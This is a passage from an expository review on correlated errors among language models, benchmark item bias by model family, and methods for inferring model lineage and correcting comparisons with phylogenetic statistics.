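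Two models with the same total score can do well on different items, and models in the same family share some of these strengths. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for items on which one family does better than its general ability predicts. Psychologists call this differential item functioning, or DIF, and test for it to find exam questions that favour one group of students over another of equal ability.

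Zheng and Yang sorted models by name into five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. Their model for the log-odds that model m answers item i correctly is

η_im + b_i + δ_if.

Here η_im is the prediction from the model's answers to other items, without using its family name, b_i is how easy the item is, and δ_if is the extra advantage or handicap of family f on that item. An item with a wide gap between its highest and lowest δ strongly favours some families.

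Next, they kept the half of each benchmark's items with the smallest gaps, preserving the mix of topics and difficulty, and scored the models again. They compared the results with random halves that had the same mix. The overall rankings barely moved, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.95, but the order of models with close scores changed much more. On MMLU-Pro, BBH, MMLU and HellaSwag, between 31 and 47 percent of pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other swapped places, compared with typically 11 to 25 percent for random halves. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, such pairs swapped no more often than with random halves.

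Only part of this effect involves families. On the same four benchmarks, near-tied models from the same family also swapped places about 10 percentage points more often than with random halves. For pairs from different families, the excess was 7 to 18 points larger. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so the results do not suggest that current tests favour a particular family, such as Qwen, overall.

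Zheng and Yang checked whether the item effects came only from a few prolific fine-tuners. They split the owners, the accounts that publish models, into two halves and estimated the effects separately in each. The same items favoured the same families in both halves, which had no models in common, as inheritance would produce.

However, different owners can start from the same base, so two fine-tunes of Llama-3-8B, one in each half, share all of their pretraining. The replication is good evidence that the pattern comes from the models the owners started from rather than from the owners' own training. Because it doesn't use new base models, it doesn't show that the next Llama base will favour the same items. A family name can also cover several separately pretrained bases, so some of the effect may come from a developer's habits or training text rather than from shared weights.

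The choice of items therefore adds more uncertainty than usual when two named models come from different families, and a lead of less than a point may depend on which items the benchmark's makers happened to include.

### When two models are both wrong

Shared wrong answers are better evidence that two models are related than shared correct answers, because good models often agree on the correct answer even when they are unrelated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same option on questions that both got wrong.

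The comparison on HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce agreement a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly have ten options, the average was 42 percent and chance would give 13 percent.

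Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agreed most. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added another 7.6. On HELM, where they lacked architecture data for many models, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models.

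The uncertainty in these estimates is probably much larger than their standard errors. The standard error for architecture is 0.1 points, based on 60,726 pairs of models. But those pairs come from only 349 models, and each model appears in 348 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. The effect of accuracy could also have a cause other than ancestry. The questions that strong models still get wrong may be ambiguous or have a mistake in the answer key, in which case every good model would give the same answer and be marked wrong.

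Shared errors distort benchmark comparisons directly when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges in place of the answer key. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

### Seventeen models, three dimensions

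Some researchers have converted error correlations into an equivalent number of independent models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391 across the 36 pairs of judges. This gives a design effect of 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.13, from which Kohli calculates 9/4.13 = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same mean correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

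The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8 percent. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent.

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The models come from eight families, and five of the models belong to the Qwen2.5-VL family. On 20,001 questions from the VQAv2 benchmark, the average correlation between two models' accuracy was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across families. The participation ratio of the correlation matrix was 2.86, which Bugaud interprets as fewer than three independent voters.

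However, the participation ratio measures the number of dimensions, not the effective number of models in an average. Of the 136 pairs of models, 15 are within families and 121 are across them, so the mean correlation is about 0.55. The design effect formula then gives an effective sample size of 17/(1 + 16 × 0.55), or about 1.7 models, for an average over all 17.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave each of five open models two different prompts to make ten judges, which had to pick the better of two responses. They also tested six of the strongest commercial models, three of them versions of Google's Gemini.

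| Models and task | Number | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugaud, image questions | 17 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 0.35 | 2.4 |
| Kohli, choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open judges | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, commercial judges | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |

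The counts in the last column describe errors on items, and errors can be correlated for reasons other than ancestry, so the counts are not the number of separate lineages.

### Hard items as a rival explanation

Suppose that nine models have nothing in common, and that each one's errors are independent of the others' once the item is fixed. In an invented benchmark, every model fails half of the items with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.7. If p is the chance of failing an item, the correlation between any two models' errors across the benchmark is

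Var(p)/[p̄(1 − p̄)],

where p̄ is the average of p. Here p̄ is 0.4 and the variance of p is 0.09, so the correlation is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. The design effect then reduces the nine models to 2.25 effective ones, almost exactly what Kohli found, although no two of them are related.

Kohli tested this explanation by using disagreement among the 100 people as a measure of difficulty. He divided the items into three levels of difficulty and shuffled each judge's errors within each level, which kept the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between judges. The shuffled data had a mean correlation of 0.060, far below 0.391. Difficulty also explained only 6.8 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5 percent with ten levels instead of three.

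That rules out difficulty for people as the main cause, but an item can be easy for people and hard for models. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and in about half of those errors the judge reported a contradiction where most people saw none. The models may count more things as contradictions than the annotators did. This shared tendency could come from similar training data, and it would raise the correlation between every pair of models, related or not.

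Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how well the open judges did. Adjusting for it left the mean correlation between commercial judges almost unchanged on one dataset (0.465 before, 0.467 after) and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But on the first dataset, the errors of commercial and open judges correlated at only 0.07. Difficulty for the open models is therefore a poor measure of difficulty for the commercial ones, and adjusting for it could hardly have changed the result.

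A better measure comes from Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, who studied 18 models from six families. For each pair of models, they defined an item's difficulty as the share of the other 16 models that failed it. They then estimated how likely each model in the pair was to fail at each level of difficulty. If the two were independent given difficulty, the probability that both fail would be the product of those two chances. The average excess over that product,

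(1/T) Σ_t (Y_it Y_jt − p_it p_jt),

measures the dependence that difficulty does not explain. Here T is the number of items, Y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and p is the estimated chance of failure. Their final index gives more weight to easy items, where a joint failure is more surprising.

They applied the same idea to identical wrong answers. Nearly every model chooses some of the same wrong options, so chance agreement can be much higher than Kim and colleagues' baseline of one third. If 70, 20 and 10 percent of failing models choose the three wrong options, two unrelated models that both fail will agree with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. With these invented figures, the popularity of certain wrong options would be enough to explain much of the 60 percent agreement on HELM.

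Kuai and colleagues still found statistically significant dependence after both adjustments. Their test may understate it, because the other 16 models include relatives of the pair. When a whole lineage inherits an error, the item looks difficult, and adjusting for difficulty then removes part of the inherited dependence that the test should measure.

### The excess within families

A simpler way to control for item difficulty is to subtract the correlation between models in different families from the correlation between models in the same family. Hard items and tempting wrong answers raise both correlations, so their effects mostly cancel. In Bugaud's data the difference is 0.67 − 0.53 = 0.14. This measures ancestry better than 2.86 or 1.7, which both depend mainly on what all the models share. If family members had been no more alike than other pairs, the participation ratio would have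 risen only from about 2.9 to 3.1.

Using only the excess gives a very different count. Suppose the whole cross-family correlation of 0.53 comes from the items. Removing it leaves 0.47 of each model's variance, of which family members share 0.14, so their remaining errors correlate at 0.14/0.47, or 0.30. A family of five then counts as 2.3 independent models and a family of two as 1.5. Adding up the eight families gives about 12 effective models out of 17. This is probably too high, since some of the 0.53 may come from shared training data or distillation. The count can therefore range from 1.7 to 12, depending on how much of the correlation the analyst attributes to the items.

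Even the excess is only a rough measure of ancestry, because Bugaud's families mix different degrees of relationship. The Qwen2.5-VL family includes three fine-tuned versions of a 7B model along with the 32B and 72B models. The two Molmo2 entries are one model with two prompts. The LLaVA family includes a model built on Mistral. When Bugaud grouped the models by their errors alone, the groups matched the families only partly, with a score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

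In other data, the excess is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Hossain and colleagues trained two Qwen judges with different random seeds, and the pair's errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39. This is 0.12 to 0.15 above the average of 0.24 between different models, an excess close to Bugaud's. But among their ten open judges, where two judges of the same family are one model with two prompts, the excess was 0.19 on one dataset and −0.08 on another. Evidently, one model's errors under two prompts can be less alike than the errors of two different models, so error correlations are reliable evidence of ancestry only when the prompts are the same.

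### One model from each family

Keeping only one model from each family removes the excess correlation within families, but not the correlation across them. Eight of Bugaud's models, one per family, would have a mean correlation of about 0.53 and count as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7 effective models, the same as all 17. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of families would count as only 1.9 effective models.

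Bugaud tried something similar by giving each family a single vote. On VQAv2, this raised accuracy by 26 percentage points on the 2.5 percent of questions where the best model was right and the majority wrong, but lowered it by 1.5 points on the 48 percent where both had been right. The gains and losses nearly cancelled. A version that gave more weight to accurate families raised overall accuracy from 86.7 to 87.2 percent.

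Kohli's panel of nine judges already had one model per family, except for two GPT-4o models and two Llama 4 models. Even if both of these same-family pairs had the panel's highest correlation, 0.60, the other 34 pairs would still average 0.38. Dropping one model from each same-family pair would leave seven judges with about 2.1 effective votes, slightly fewer than the full panel has.

Among the commercial judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated about as strongly between companies (0.42) as among the three Gemini models (0.40). Adding five much weaker open models raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because strong and weak models made different mistakes. This greater independence did not make up for the weaker models' lower accuracy. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for three commercial models from different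 companies.

Keeping one model per family stops a large lineage from dominating an average, but it can miss related models because company names don't always show which models share ancestry. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two are related, and a researcher who chose one model per company would have counted both.

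## Reconstructing lineage when it is not recorded

Correcting for ancestry requires a family tree, and for many models nobody outside the developer knows it. On Hugging Face, whoever uploads a model can name its base in the model card, the page that describes the model. But this entry is optional and nobody verifies it, as Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) note in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*. Cards can also be vague. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) mentions two chat models, Orca-2-13B and Vicuna-7B-v1.1, whose cards list Llama as the base but not which version.

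Developers of closed models often don't disclose whether a new version comes from a new pretraining run. Outsiders have to guess from the model's behaviour, which is ambiguous. For example, if a new version answers only half as many questions about obscure facts as the old one, it may have a new base model, or the developer may have trained the old base to decline questions when it is unsure.

A correction can require knowing whether two models are related, the shape of their family tree, and its branch lengths in units of score variance. Existing methods estimate relatedness and tree shape with varying accuracy, but they don't provide branch lengths in those units.

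### Comparing weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which are small calculations that run side by side. Reordering a layer's units, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's output. Their order comes from the random weights at the start of pretraining, and fine-tuning adjusts the units without reordering them. Two models with a common ancestor therefore have similar units in the same positions, while the units of two separately pretrained models match no better in their original order than in a random one.

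Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a statistical test on this fact. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from separate random weights. The test has three steps:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are.
2. Shuffle the units of one model at random and measure the similarity again, repeating this T times.
3. Count the shuffled copies that are at least as similar as the original. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1)/(T + 1).

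If the models are independent, the original order is one of T + 1 equally likely orders, so the p-value is exact. This holds whatever data the developers used, as long as training treats all units alike, as standard methods do.

With 99 shuffles the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues devised a faster version. It pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best match overall, and tests whether paired units tend to have the same position. If the models are independent, the pairing is random. Each layer gives a p-value, and a standard formula combines them.

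They tried this on 21 open models with the architecture of Llama-2-7B, including six base models. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the test identified all of them with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of its original training. Unrelated pairs gave unremarkable p-values. Vicuna-7B-v1.1 tested as independent of Llama 2 (p = 0.16 and 0.64 in two versions of the test), so its vague model card presumably refers to the original Llama.

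Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its units after fine-tuning. Anyone who shuffles a layer has to shuffle two sets of weights together, so Zhu and colleagues added a test that compares those two sets. The test's result is not an exact p-value, but it behaved like one across 141 unrelated pairs of models and was close to zero for every related pair. The test also works on models of different sizes.

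Meta reported making Llama 3.2-3B by pruning the larger Llama 3.1-8B, which means removing parts of it. Zhu and colleagues later compared every block of layers in one model with every block in the other and identified which of the original 32 blocks had probably become the smaller model's 28. The 8,192 units kept in the first block came from throughout the original 14,336. A researcher who assumed that each size of Llama had its own pretraining run would count these two models as separate base models.

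The test treats two models as independent if they had separate starting weights. Two OLMo models that differed only in their starting weights and data order tested as independent, and a model trained on another's outputs would also test as independent of it. The test also cannot distinguish a parent and child from two siblings. But yes-or-no results for every pair are enough to sort models into lineages, which gives a two-level tree, with lineages branching from the root and models branching from their lineage.

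Finding the branches within a lineage requires measuring the distance between models. Ogawa and colleagues fine-tuned small families of models and linked them so that the total distance between linked models' weights was as small as possible. This recovered every parent-child link, but not which model was the parent. Deliberate changes to the weights can defeat such comparisons. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that weight-based methods can fail after certain transformations of a model, while methods based on internal activity may match unrelated models.

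### Comparing outputs

Closed models leave only their outputs to compare. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics. Geneticists compare populations by how often each variant of a gene, called an allele, occurs in them. In PhyloLM a model is a population, a prompt is a gene, and the tokens that the model produces next are the alleles. Let P₁(a|g) be the share of model 1's answers to prompt g that begin with token a. The similarity of two models is

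S = Σ P₁(a|g)P₂(a|g) / √[Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²],

where each sum covers all prompts and tokens, and the distance is −log S. In an invented case with one prompt, model 1 continues with "the" 60 percent of the time and "a" 40 percent, and model 2 does the reverse. Then S is 0.48/0.52, or 0.92, and the distance is 0.08. Models split text into tokens differently, so Yax and colleagues compared the first four characters of each continuation when the tokens did not correspond.

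The final setup uses 128 prompts with 32 answers each, which costs about a tenth as much as running MMLU. Neighbour joining then builds the tree. It joins two models that are close to each other and far from the rest, replaces them with a node, and repeats. For five derivatives of Mistral-7B with a documented history, mathematics prompts gave exactly the right tree, while programming prompts gave the right shape but put the root in the wrong place.

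Yax and colleagues then applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models mostly formed separate clusters, but OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model were mixed together, probably because their developers had used versions of the same web text. Neighbour joining also places every model at a tip, including base models that belong at a node. The closed models were harder to compare because chat services add hidden text to a prompt, so two models may be responding to different words. Only 14 of the 45 closed models gave plain continuations.

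In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues compared whole answers instead of single tokens. They gave 305 models 600 prompts and used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then compressed each model's lists into one short list. The distance between two models' short lists measures how differently the models behave. To test the method, they took 83 pairs that Hugging Face records as related and 83 random pairs they assumed were unrelated. A classifier using these distances was right about 92 percent of the time on pairs it had not seen, compared with 74 percent for PhyloLM. Guessing that models from the same organisation are related was right 59 percent of the time.

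Half of the classifier's test pairs were related, but related pairs are much rarer in a typical collection. A collection of 100 models from 20 lineages of five has 200 related pairs and 4,750 unrelated ones. The published figures imply that the classifier detects about 96 percent of related pairs and wrongly links about 12 percent of unrelated ones. In this collection, that would mean 191 correct links and 565 false ones, and a few false links are enough to merge separate lineages. An accuracy of 92 percent is therefore not enough to sort a large collection reliably, although a stricter threshold would reduce the false links and some apparent errors may be undocumented relationships.

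Models can resemble each other because they share weights or because they share training data. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared 32 models by their 20 most likely next tokens on 250 factual prompts. Pythia models of different sizes, which share training data but no weights, had an average overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for three fine-tuned models and their bases. Correcting for words that two models tend to use whatever the prompt lowered these averages to 0.35 and 0.33.

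Wu, Zhao and Chen also tried to identify the bases of five distilled models that DeepSeek had built on Qwen and Llama. The closest match came from the right lineage in three of the five cases. It was the true base in one case and a chat model made from the same base in two. In the other two cases, the closest match was a model with a different base. Whenever the true base was not the closest match, it was the second closest.

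Ogawa and colleagues aimed to reconstruct the order of fine-tuning from the probabilities that models assign to given answers. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of its training answers, and later derivatives keep much of this gain. For a possible parent f and child m, let δ be the average change in log-probability from f to m on one task. If f really is the parent, one task should show a large gain and the others almost none. A grandparent would leave gains on at least two tasks, and a descendant would leave a loss on at least one. They therefore score each possible link as

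s = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the two largest changes and δ_min is the smallest or most negative. The method selects the tree with the highest total score.

In tests on 25 trees of seven or nine models, the method found the right parent for 74 percent of models when it used the actual training examples, and for 56 percent when it used new examples of the same tasks. Attaching every model directly to the base gives 32 percent. On trees built on an 8-billion-parameter model, the method did worse than that with new examples, finding only 23 percent of parents. The main results assume that the researcher knows the base and all the fine-tuning tasks, that no intermediate model is missing, and that every model has one parent. Each tree had a single base, so the experiment did not test whether the method could assign models to the right lineage.

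### Relatedness, shape and branch lengths

| Method | Access needed | Relatedness | Tree shape | Unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | All 69 related pairs found | Lineages only | None |
| Distance between weights | Weights | Not tested | All links, no direction | Change in weights |
| PhyloLM | Sampled tokens | 74% of pairs correct | Unrooted tree | Token frequencies |
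| LLM DNA | Whole answers | About 92% of pairs correct | Tree with an estimated root | Meaning of answers |
| TokenPrint | Likeliest next tokens | Confuses ancestry with shared data | True base in top two, 5 of 5 | Shared tokens |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Probabilities of given answers | Assumed | 56–74% of parents correct | Log-probability |

None of these distances is in units of score variance, and they are hard to convert. Wu, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and found that its distance from its starting point was 0.69 after 10 examples and only 0.80 after 10,000. Variance corresponds to squared distance, so the first 10 examples would account for about three quarters of the variance along the branch. They probably would not account for three quarters of the change in a mathematics score.

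It is safer to take only the tree's shape from these methods and estimate the branch lengths from the benchmark scores. If the tree has two levels and all its tips are equally far from the root, the analysis needs only one number for each trait, the correlation between sibling models. Estimating that correlation takes many base models, even if the tree is accurate.

### Correcting behaviour with a tree built from behaviour

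Suppose the four models in the earlier contrast example came from four separate pretraining runs. The right tree would then be a star, and the correlation between mathematics and programming would be 0.92. A researcher who didn't know this and built a tree from the models' behaviour might well pair A with B and C with D, because the models in each pair score alike. The correction would then treat similar skills as inherited and lower the correlation to 0.47, removing part of the effect under study.

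A tree built from behavioural distances may not be independent of benchmark scores, because the distances contain information about ability. Yax and colleagues used theirs to predict scores on six benchmarks for model families left out of the fitting, and the predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.68 on average. This is useful for estimating a new model's score with little compute, but it makes the distances less suitable for correcting those scores. *LLM DNA* also took some of its prompts from MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC, which a researcher might want to correct.

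Other results suggest that ability is not the main source of the resemblance. *TokenPrint* adjusted for differences in size and factual accuracy, and models from the same lineage group still overlapped more. The difference in accuracy alone identified such pairs no better than chance. Two Pythia models already resembled each other after 0.7 percent of their training, when they could answer only 2 percent of the factual prompts. *LLM DNA* worked at least as well with prompts made of random words, reaching 95 percent accuracy, so detecting relatedness does not require test questions. But answers to random words are still behaviour, and models from unrelated developers could give similar answers if they were trained in similar ways.

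Comparing weights avoids mistaking similar skills for shared ancestry, because similar skills do not put similar units in the same positions. When the weights are not available, the prompts used to compare behaviour should at least be unrelated to the benchmark, as they were in the work of Yax and colleagues. Random words are an easy choice. Researchers can also use behaviour only to sort models into lineages, ignoring the finer distances between models, so that a slight resemblance in skill does not change the branch lengths. If the collection includes enough models with documented bases, they can repeat the analysis on those alone and see whether the answer changes.

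### What a wrong tree does

Biologists have long had to work with uncertain trees. Stone (2011), in *Why the phylogenetic regression appears robust to tree misspecification*, showed that errors in branch lengths change only how much weight the regression gives to contrasts from different parts of the tree. This usually makes little difference, although Stone identified conditions in which it does. Unresolved splits should also have only modest effects.

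The order of fine-tuning within a lineage, which Ogawa and colleagues found hard to recover, is therefore less of a concern. A researcher who doesn't know it can attach every derivative directly to its base. Reweighting is more harmful when siblings and bases give opposite results, as in the four-model example.

Using the wrong tree altogether is much worse. In biology, this often happens because a single gene can have a different history from the species that carry it. Adams, Roa Lozano and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *A Tale of Too Many Trees*. They simulated two unrelated traits on either the gene's tree or the species' tree, then analysed them with the same tree or the other one. With the right tree, about 5 percent of tests were false positives, which is the expected rate. With the wrong tree, the rate was much higher and grew with the number of species. For traits influenced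 by two genes, it reached about 50 percent on trees of 1,000 species, even when the trees conflicted relatively little. A collection with thousands of derivative models and a few wrongly assigned base models could have the same problem.

### One model under the wrong base

Suppose B's card wrongly names Base 2. The scores and branch lengths in the four-model example stay the same, but the tree now has A alone under Base 1 and B, C and D under Base 2. The algorithm first compares C with D, then B with the average of C and D, and finally A with the estimate for Base 2.

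| Comparison | Difference (X, Y) | Summed branch length | Standardized contrast (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C − D | −2, 2 | 2 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| B − average of C and D | −9, −11 | 1.5 | −7.35, −8.98 |
| A − Base 2 | −8, −5.33 | 9.33 | −2.62, −1.75 |

The squares sum to 62.9 for X and 85.7 for Y, and the products sum to 68.6, so the correlation is 0.93. It was 0.47 with the correct tree and 0.92 with no correction. The p-value falls from 0.53 with the correct tree to 0.07. One wrong entry has undone the whole correction, yet the result looks more trustworthy than an uncorrected one because the analysis has supposedly accounted for ancestry.

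The comparison of B with C and D distorts the result. The large gap between the two bases now appears as a difference between siblings on short branches, so the algorithm treats it as very strong evidence. A contrast so much larger than the others is a reason to check the model's origin, but it doesn't prove that the tree is wrong, since unusually heavy fine-tuning could produce the same contrast.

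Robust estimators can limit the effect of such contrasts. Adams, Roa Lozano and colleagues tried one that minimises absolute instead of squared errors, and describe it as a promising but imperfect remedy. It does not help here, because the false contrast is extreme in both traits and there are only two others to offset it. The fitted slope is 1.22, even steeper than the least-squares slope of 1.09.

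The same mistake hardly changes the effective sample size for the mean, which is about 2.2 on either tree when the sibling correlation is 0.8. A researcher who only wants an average can tolerate a few wrongly assigned models, as long as the errors don't create or remove a lineage.

### Averaging over candidate trees

When several trees are plausible, the simplest precaution is to run the analysis on each. *Drift and Genome Complexity Revisited* does this for a regression of genome size on the product of population size and mutation rate in 29 species. Without a tree, the slope was −1.17 and highly significant. Phylogenetic regression with two rival arrangements of the animal tree and three sets of branch lengths gave slopes between −0.34 and 0.05, none significant.

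The choice between the two arrangements made almost no difference. Branch lengths mattered much more once the analysis used an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model, which allows a pull toward an optimum. With equal branch lengths, the slope was −0.20 and not significant. With lengths from fossils or genetic data, the tree had practically no effect on the fitted model, and the slope returned to about −1.15. The models with equal branch lengths fitted best, which favours the weaker result, but a reader who saw only one of these analyses would not know how much the slope depended on branch lengths.

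To combine the results, the researcher gives each tree k a weight w_k, the probability that it is right. If the slope on that tree is β_k with variance V_k, the average and its variance are

β̄ = Σ w_k β_k and Var = Σ w_k [V_k + (β_k − β̄)²].

The squared term adds the variation in slope between trees to the uncertainty within each tree. Suppose the evidence gives an 80 percent chance that B comes from Base 1 and a 20 percent chance that it comes from Base 2. The slope is 0.47 (standard error 0.62) if B comes from Base 1 and 1.09 (standard error 0.29) if it comes from Base 2. The average slope is 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 × 1.09 = 0.59, with a standard error of 0.62.

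The weights for the trees should come from evidence about ancestry. Weighting by precision, as analysts often do when they combine separate studies, would favour the wrong tree here because it has the smaller standard error. A researcher who infers ancestry from outputs can resample the prompts with replacement, rebuild the tree many times and count how often B joins each base. This accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, but a consistent error, such as mistaking shared training data for ancestry, would remain in the average.

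A different method averages the covariance matrices before fitting a single regression. Adams, Roa Lozano and colleagues used such a matrix for traits that several genes influence, where each gene's tree contributes to the trait. In the example, the same weights give a covariance of 3.2 between A and B and 0.8 between B and each of C and D, and the slope is 0.66. But the averaged matrix describes a model that inherits partly from both bases. If B has only one parent and the researcher doesn't know which, averaging the slopes is the right choice. With two candidate trees, reporting both slopes as well is more informative, because their average, 0.59, is not the estimate on either tree.

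## Models with several parents: merging, distillation and shared data

An averaged covariance matrix approximately describes a model with two parents, though it is the wrong choice for a model with one parent whose identity is uncertain. Biologists call a point where a lineage inherits from more than one parent a reticulation, and a family tree with such points a network. Hybrid species are the usual example. Language models gain extra parents through merging and distillation. They can also resemble each other because their developers used the same training text or aimed at the same benchmarks.

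### How a model comes to resemble several others

Merging combines the weights of existing models without further training. In the simplest version, each weight of the new model is the average of its parents' corresponding weights. This works only if weights in the same position have the same function, which is usually true of two derivatives of one base model but not of two separately pretrained models. Most merges therefore probably join two branches of a single lineage. Such a merge complicates the tree within that lineage but doesn't link different base models, so it hardly affects the effective sample size for a mean.

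Distillation crosses lineages more easily. The student keeps the weights of its own base but learns to reproduce a teacher's answers. The teacher can be any model whose outputs the developer can collect. Comparing weights would identify the Llama base of the distilled model that hedged so differently from its siblings, but not its DeepSeek teacher.

Shared training text can make base models alike even if they have no common ancestor. Synthetic data, which is text written by a model, does this when several developers use the same collection. It is also a form of distillation, because the text carries some habits of the model that wrote it. A tree can represent some, but not all, of this sharing with an extra branch above the bases. For example, Base 1 might share code with Base 2 and mathematics text with Base 3, while Bases 2 and 3 share no training text. No tree fits this pattern, because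 if Bases 2 and 3 each share a branch from the root with Base 1, they must also share the start of that branch with each other.

Models can also converge without inheriting anything from each other. Spiro (2026), *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, lists 14 features of network design that different research groups invented three to five times each. One of them, attention, lets a network weigh some parts of its input more than others. It had four origins even if we count only inventions from different fields with no authors in common. Research groups read each other's papers, so even these inventions may not be fully independent.

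Spiro also reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.77, and suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data. The correlation alone cannot establish this, because if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, three models that answered 50 percent to every question would also have perfectly correlated errors.

Convergence is a different problem from shared ancestry. If ten developers separately tune ten unrelated base models for mathematics, and programming also improves each time, the results are ten separate observations of the two skills rising together. This is the kind of evidence that comparative biologists look for. But if the developers tuned for both benchmarks, that shared aim explains the result, and the repetition is not evidence that one skill helps the other. No correction for ancestry can distinguish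 these cases, so the researcher has to find out what the developers trained for.

### Siblings that are closer than parent and child

Shared aims may be visible in model family trees. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked each derivative to the parent named in its tags. To compare two models, they counted the terms in each model's metadata, which includes its task, licence and languages, gave rare terms more weight, and measured how well the weighted counts matched. They included only fine-tunes in this analysis and left out merges, which ensured that no model had more than one parent.

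Members of the same family matched better than random pairs, as inheritance would predict. However, siblings matched each other better than either matched their parent, whereas Brownian motion predicts that they would match their parent better. If each fine-tuning branch has length v and the trait changes at rate s², the expected squared difference is s²v between parent and child and 2s²v between siblings, because both siblings have changed.

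Now suppose that fine-tuning also moves every child by the same amount, d. The expected squared differences become

parent and child: s²v + d²

siblings: 2s²v.

The shared movement cancels between siblings, so they are closer to each other than to their base whenever d² is greater than s²v, meaning that the shared movement exceeds one standard deviation of the random change. In this case, the assumption that a trait is equally likely to move up or down fails. The four-model illustration had the same pattern once the bases had scores. In mathematics, A and B were 5 and 7 points above Base 1 but only 2 points apart.

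Individual traits also moved in consistent directions. Parent and child had different licences in 15 percent of 320,065 links. Laufer and colleagues found a single ordering of 20 common licences, broadly from restrictive to permissive, that fits the direction of 84 percent of these changes. The listed task changed in 23 percent of links, and 95 percent of those changes fit a single ordering of tasks.

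These traits come from metadata, not benchmark scores, and uploading software may explain part of the resemblance. About 30 percent of derivatives have model cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated", and two fine-tunes made with the same tool could match because the tool filled in the same terms. A base with 500 children also contributes 124,750 sibling pairs, while a base with two contributes one, so the study's 119.8 million sibling pairs are far from independent and the average mostly describes the most popular bases.

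When the data are scores, subtracting the average gain, as in the four-model illustration, is enough only if the derivatives of every base gain about the same amount. If the gain differs between bases, perhaps because weak bases have more room to improve, siblings share an extra effect, and the analyst should add the variance of that effect to their covariance.

### Replacing the tree with a network

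A network needs a rule for what a model with two parents inherits. Teo, Bastide and Ané (2024), in *Leveraging graphical model techniques to study evolution on phylogenetic networks*, describe a rule that Bastide and colleagues used in 2018. The hybrid starts at a weighted average of its parents' values. If H inherits a share γ from A and the rest from B, then

X_H = γX_A + (1 − γ)X_B.

The entries of the covariance matrix follow from this. For any model J that does not descend from H,

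Cov(H, J) = γCov(A, J) + (1 − γ)Cov(B, J),

and the variance of H is

Var(H) = γ²Var(A) + (1 − γ)²Var(B) + 2γ(1 − γ)Cov(A, B).

Any later change adds variance in proportion to branch length, as on a tree. The analyst puts these entries into C and uses the same phylogenetic regression formula as before.

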